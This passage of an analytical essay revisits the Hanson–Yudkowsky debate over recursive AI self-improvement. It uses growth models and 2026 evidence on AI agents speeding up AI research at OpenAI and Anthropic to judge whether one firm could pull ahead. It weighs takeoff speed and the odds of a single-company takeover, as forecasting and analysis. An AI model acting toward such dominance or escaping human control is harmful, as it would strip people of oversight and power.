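and the solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant set by the starting point. As t approaches C, y goes to infinity.

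The same thing is easier to see in steps. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers now think twice as fast, so the second takes 9 months of calendar time, the third 4.5, and so on. The sum 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … comes to 36 months, by which time there have been infinitely many doublings. (The equation gets there sooner, in about 26 months, because the engineers benefit from each small gain at once instead of waiting for the full doubling.)

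Yudkowsky said that none of this would happen. Physics does not allow infinite computation in a finite time, and chip progress might stall long before that. If the engineers ran at 64 times human speed, a stall that felt like ten years to them would last about eight weeks on the calendar. The model also leaves out the extra researchers that cheap computing would allow, and it covers only faster minds, though he thought smarter ones were the interesting part.

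It also has to assume that robots speed up along with the engineers. Suppose instead that half of the original 18-month cycle is spent building and testing equipment, which faster thinking can't shorten. The doublings then take 18 months, 13.5, 11.25 and so on, but never less than nine, so progress levels off at about twice its original speed. Yudkowsky allowed for this by saying that if hands and sensors are the limit, their rate of progress should go into the equation. The speedup then depends heavily on how quickly an AI could improve factories.

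### Hanson's complaint about the word

Hanson replied that "recursive" could mean two things. If it meant that growth accelerates, nobody yet knew whether sped-up engineers were recursive. If it meant a loop in which each factor helps the next, nobody knew whether the loop would accelerate, since many such loops never do. He added that Yudkowsky's model was "extremely stark" and left out what even the simplest growth models include.

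Yudkowsky said that adding a recursion meant replacing a curve y = F(t) with dy/dt = F(y), so that the rate of progress depends on what the system has already achieved rather than on time. The result need not shoot upwards, and if F is flat, progress can stall for a billion years. Hanson pointed out that a replacement either happens or doesn't, so Engelbart could not have been "not recursive enough". Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was neither strong nor sustained. He compared Engelbart's computers to bonds with low interest rates, which didn't earn enough to buy many more bonds.

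Hanson has the stronger argument here. Yudkowsky was using one word for both a change of equation and a matter of degree, and the degree decides whether Engelbart or an AI pulls ahead. The change of equation turns linear growth into compound growth, but someone still has to find out whether the rate is 4% or 0.004%.

Yudkowsky tried once more, saying that what mattered was whether much better or worse computers would change Intel's progress tremendously or only by a small fraction. Hanson asked where the line between "tremendous" and "fractional" fell. He said Yudkowsky might define it in a very simple model, but Hanson didn't see how to extend that definition to realistic models.

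In a simple model the line is easy to draw. Suppose an AI's rate of improvement is proportional to its ability raised to some power. If the power is below 1, its percentage growth slows as it improves. At exactly 1, its ability grows like compound interest, and above 1 it becomes infinite in a finite time. For the engineers running on their own chips, the power is 2. Hanson's doubt about realistic models is harder to answer, because someone has to measure that power for real research, with its shortages of equipment and data. Economists had at least started on the general problem. Yudkowsky wrote on 24 November that they did not seem to ask where discoveries come from, but he withdrew the remark when Hanson and a reader pointed him to their work on how an economy's own research drives its growth.

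By 10 December Hanson's main complaint was about diminishing returns. He wrote that mathematics that leaves them out can suggest growth to infinity, but a real foom needs a loop "much stronger than contrary muting effects". Yudkowsky agreed that returns must diminish eventually, but not at the human level, because human minds have so many visible flaws. He argued that scientists waste much of their effort on red herrings and silly ideas, and that cutting this waste alone might speed up their thinking a thousandfold. Hanson replied that noticing that a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't mean you know how to make a car. He was right that a visible flaw may be hard to fix. Yudkowsky had given a reason to think that better minds are possible, but he had not shown that each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

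He later stated the problem more carefully. *New report*, his announcement of the 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identifies the key quantity as the sustained returns that a mind can reinvest in improving itself. He listed the size of these returns among the open questions.

### What deep learning did to the argument

In a published conversation from 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo told Yudkowsky that his early writing had relied too much on one powerful abstraction, repeated self-improvement, and had paid too little attention to how such abstractions get messier in the real world. Yudkowsky answered that everyone knows the world is messy, and that this fact is useless unless you can use it to work out which way a prediction will be wrong. He described his mistake differently, saying that his argument about self-improvement was still correct but that researchers had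 first got powerful AI without any self-improvement, by applying thousands of specialised chips to a problem.

Ngo replied that an argument of this kind depends on the unstated premise that nothing else will come along and make it much less relevant. Yudkowsky accepted this and said he had learned to state such premises explicitly.

He also told Ngo that he had always meant self-improvement to carry an AI far beyond the human level, not up to it. His 2008 posts only partly support this. On 3 December he described the main nightmare as an AI that starts out dumber than its programmers, reaches a k above 1 and improves itself to the level of a very smart human. He thought it less likely that researchers would push an AI smoothly up to average human ability while it lacked the insight to improve itself, and said that if they did, it would count against him to some degree. Deep learning has been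 much closer to the second scenario.

Yudkowsky drew a different lesson later in September 2021, writing that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than in the picture he had presented to Hanson, and that reality could again turn out more extreme than the cases he felt sure of. This is a fair warning about speed, but people and added computing power had driven those gains, so the gains don't measure k for an AI that works on itself.

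## What AI research and AI startups show on the disputed points

Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate, written for Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, gives UberTool its own section and lists it as the last of Hanson's three challenges to Yudkowsky's theory. The first two were that Yudkowsky had not tested his concepts on familiar cases and that they fit the record of past growth poorly. Sotala explains Yudkowsky's answer with a simple calculation. If A makes B 50% better, and B accounts for 5% of A's performance, A gains 2.5%, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If B accounts for half, A gains 25%.

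*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, begins with the 2008 debate but leaves out UberTool. It covers a later dispute between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had revived some of Hanson's arguments in 2018. Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, but he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

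Yudkowsky questioned why growth should stay so smooth once research makes the researchers themselves faster. Minds running a million times faster than ours would live through the time from Socrates to Turing in under 21 hours, so he asked why they would need 18 months to produce the next generation of chips. Christiano replied that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is good at it.

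If Christiano is right, a firm that reaches a strong self-improvement loop will have rivals with slightly weaker ones, which counts against the UberTool scenario. But Christiano was arguing about how sudden takeoff would be, while Hanson was asking whether one firm could pull away. A smooth takeoff could still be local if the leader's advantage kept growing.

### How strong the loop is

Mediocre self-improvement now exists, and AI companies have begun to measure it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, finish the research tasks that staff give them. In October the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half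 of tasks* (2026). Researchers also changed what they delegated, so some of the rise may come from choosing tasks better.

AI agents did much better at some jobs than others. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

Doubling the success rate of AI agents can speed up research by much less than a factor of two. Suppose a researcher has ten three-hour tasks, plus 30 hours of choosing experiments, waiting for them and interpreting the results. She gives all ten tasks to agents, spends half an hour on each task briefing the agent and checking its work, and redoes the failures herself. If the agents succeed 23% of the time, everything takes about 58 hours instead of 60, so she works 3% faster. If they succeed 46% of the time, it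 takes about 51 hours, and she works 17% faster.

This calculation may be too pessimistic, because it leaves out experiments that nobody would have had time to run without agents. The Rundown AI reports that agents at OpenAI run for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Staff complained about the agents' research judgement and attributed a sample of the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra to people. But they also said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This is a tool-aid cycle in which the tool helped produce insights, which a computer mouse could not have done.

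METR, which evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the speed of research directly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot check that attribution.

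Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that benchmarks resemble real research. He compares estimates of the longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours for the best model at the start of September. The central estimate from OpenAI's own work is 1/133 of that, or about 12 minutes.

Naam's comparison is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat benchmark hours as hours of research. It is weaker evidence against METR's finding, which is about how fast scores rose at a different company. Naam answers one objection, that Anthropic may be far ahead. Even the low end of METR's range is a 10% faster pace for the whole company, five times the 2% that Yudkowsky allowed Engelbart's writer for better text editing.

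Whether faster research leads to a foom depends mainly on whether each speedup brings the next one sooner. If AI doubles the speed of research once and then adds nothing more, it is just a very good tool. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### Returns to research

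The research group Forethought has studied when acceleration compounds. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that once AI automates AI research, feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The key quantity is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Software that is twice as efficient does the same work with half the computing power.

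Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so doubling their efficiency doubles the research they do. Suppose also that the first doubling takes a year.

- If r is 0.5, the next doubling takes two years and the one after that four.
- If r is 1, every doubling takes a year.
- If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and on paper infinitely many fit into 3.4 years.

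In general each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

Both r and Yudkowsky's multiplication factor k have a threshold at 1. When k is below 1, an improvement leads to a limited total of further improvements, as with the lathe that gained 53% and stopped, whereas growth with r below 1 continues without limit but keeps slowing. Only r can give the speed of progress, because it relates progress to the amount of research, while k doesn't include time.

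The parameter also makes Hanson's complaint about diminishing returns more precise. In the simple model where an AI improves in proportion to its ability raised to some power, that power is 2 − 1/r. Yudkowsky used a power of 2 for his imaginary engineers, who ran on their own chips. This requires r to be infinite, so he had assumed that each doubling takes no more research than the last.

Nobody has measured r well enough to say whether it is above or below 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes the evidence for increasing returns as suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models badly specified, and calls for targeted experiments. One reader of that post would rather study what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data. Both kinds of work seem worth doing, since r matters most once AI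 can do nearly all the research.

### How much of its own progress a firm can make

Yudkowsky's UberTool made only 1% of the progress it used, so a 50% improvement in its own work made little difference. An AI company makes a much larger share of the progress it uses. Cotra divides progress in AI into two factors that multiply together. One is the computing power used for training, which grows largely through buying or renting more chips. The other is "compute multipliers", the better algorithms and designs that researchers produce to get more out of each chip.

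If software and chips have each supplied half of past progress, and the supply of chips keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, or two and a half times as fast if it has supplied two-thirds. Cotra's estimate is in this range. If the supply of chips stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast to keep the old pace, assuming an even split.

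Research needs chips as well as labour, because people have to test their ideas. Cotra assumes, for simplicity, that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and that each can make up for a shortage of the other. On those assumptions, a company needs nine times the labour to discover things three times as fast with the same chips. Allowing for uncertainty and for ideas getting harder to find, she estimates very roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the agreement with Cotra's estimate may be luck.

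Cotra means that each researcher lives through ten working days for every day outside, not that there are ten times as many researchers. Yudkowsky made the same distinction in 2008, when he told Hanson that nine women can't have a baby in one month. Hanson preferred to treat labour as a single quantity that combines numbers, hours, speed and training. The distinction matters for UberTool because a rival cannot match a gain in speed just by hiring. Cotra doubts that any number of new staff could have given Anthropic the same boost.

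Her assumption about chips is optimistic in one respect, because it implies that extra labour always helps. If an experiment needs a minimum amount of computing power that cleverness can't replace, extra labour eventually achieves nothing. Even on her assumption, doubling the labour on fixed chips increases research effort by only 41%, and r has to be above 2 instead of 1 for progress to accelerate. Better software may lower that threshold by reducing the computing power each experiment needs.

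METR's result is some evidence that labour can substitute for chips, since the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Lorica reports that the team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. OpenAI's experimenters each ran a record number of experiments in August, but the company's computing power had also grown substantially, which makes the agents' contribution hard to isolate, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

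The agents themselves run on chips, so a company has to buy part of even the extra labour. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. A company can also have a good model and still lack the chips to meet demand for it. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in July 2026, three days after unveiling its model Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity.

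*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, separates the loop in which AI improves its own software from loops in which AI designs better chips or helps to build more factories. A company can run the software loop largely in-house, but today's leading developers depend on firms such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for chip designs and factories. Hanson's essay on self-sufficiency therefore describes the hardware side of AI well. The software side is much closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, and how far it can go on its own depends on r.

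### Whether advances leak

Hanson expected information leaks to keep competitors close together. One test is how long developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, take to match the best closed models. For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time from the public sale of the first closed model with an equal score to the public release of the open model's weights.

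Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports a Mozilla estimate that falls between Kimi's lag and Ergo's.

These lags have not grown much. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. For the products that companies sell, Hanson's expectation has held up well. But if the leaders now improve twice as fast, they make as much progress in 90 days as they used to make in 180, so the gap in ability can grow even when the lag in time stays the same.

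A rival three months behind would not have stopped the UberTool of the earlier example. UberTool's output doubled every month, so a rival on the same path would always be an eighth of its size, and both would pull ahead of the rest of the world within two years. That outcome would fit neither Hanson's picture of a broadly shared takeoff nor a takeover by a single project.

How the followers keep up is in dispute. One explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. American officials accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale, while Chinese officials have defended it as a standard technique. The answer matters a good deal for UberTool, because distillation requires access to the stronger model, so rivals could not use it to copy a firm that sells nothing. If the followers instead rely on published research, staff who change jobs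 or their own discoveries, keeping a model private delays them much less.

Raschka's comparison also covers only public models, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. METR examined unreleased models at Anthropic. Mowshowitz argues that looking only at public models could show a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, and that the acceleration is visible only when internal models are included. If a company keeps its best model private for three months, a public lag of three months becomes a real lag of six.

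Companies think that information about their methods is worth protecting. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic sells its models, but it protects information about its methods as UberTool would.

### Would the investor now sign?

Investors have now funded plans that resemble UberTool's. Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million in May 2026, at a valuation of $4.65 billion, to build AI that improves itself. Ricursive Intelligence, a separate company, raised $300 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $4 billion, to build AI that designs chips. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, was valued at $32 billion in 2025.

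Safe Superintelligence is the closest to UberTool in its secrecy and its refusal to sell products along the way. It announced at the start that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. It had released no product by November 2025, when Sutskever said in an interview he might change the plan, partly because people need to see powerful AI in use. That reason resembles the reader's objection that UberTool would lack outside feedback.

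Ricursive has the clearest tool-aid cycle, in which AI designs chips and the chips run better AI. Its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, had already led work at Google on AlphaChip, which helped lay out several generations of the company's AI chips. That gave investors something close to the working prototype that the professional among Hanson's readers had asked for. But the cycle depends on other companies' factories, and Ricursive plans to sell its tools to chip makers, so its customers would share in the gains. Recursive Superintelligence is aiming for a loop in software, which would depend least on outsiders, though it would still need other companies' chips.

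None of the three companies offers its investors world domination. But the only company with a superintelligence might be able to dominate most industries, as UberTool hoped to, even without planning to.

The best public evidence of a working loop comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which differ from UberTool in that they sell their models and spend the proceeds on the next ones. METR's work at Anthropic was roughly the confidential check that UberTool could have offered an investor. It found one doubling of speed, which is not enough to establish a series of doublings. Cotra reports that Anthropic said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. She thinks it has already done so.

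The startups' valuations don't show how likely a takeover is, because other outcomes could justify the same prices. If Recursive Superintelligence would be worth $10 trillion after a takeover and nothing otherwise, a price of $4.65 billion would imply a chance of about one in 2,000. But a 15.5% chance of becoming an ordinary AI company worth $30 billion justifies the same price with no chance of a takeover. A larger company might also buy the startup for its staff, and investors in such rounds usually have the right to get their money back before the founders receive anything.

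One in 2,000 is also not a firm upper limit, because a victorious company might not honour its shares. If investors thought there was only a one in a thousand chance that it would, the same share price would be compatible with a nearly one in two chance of takeover.
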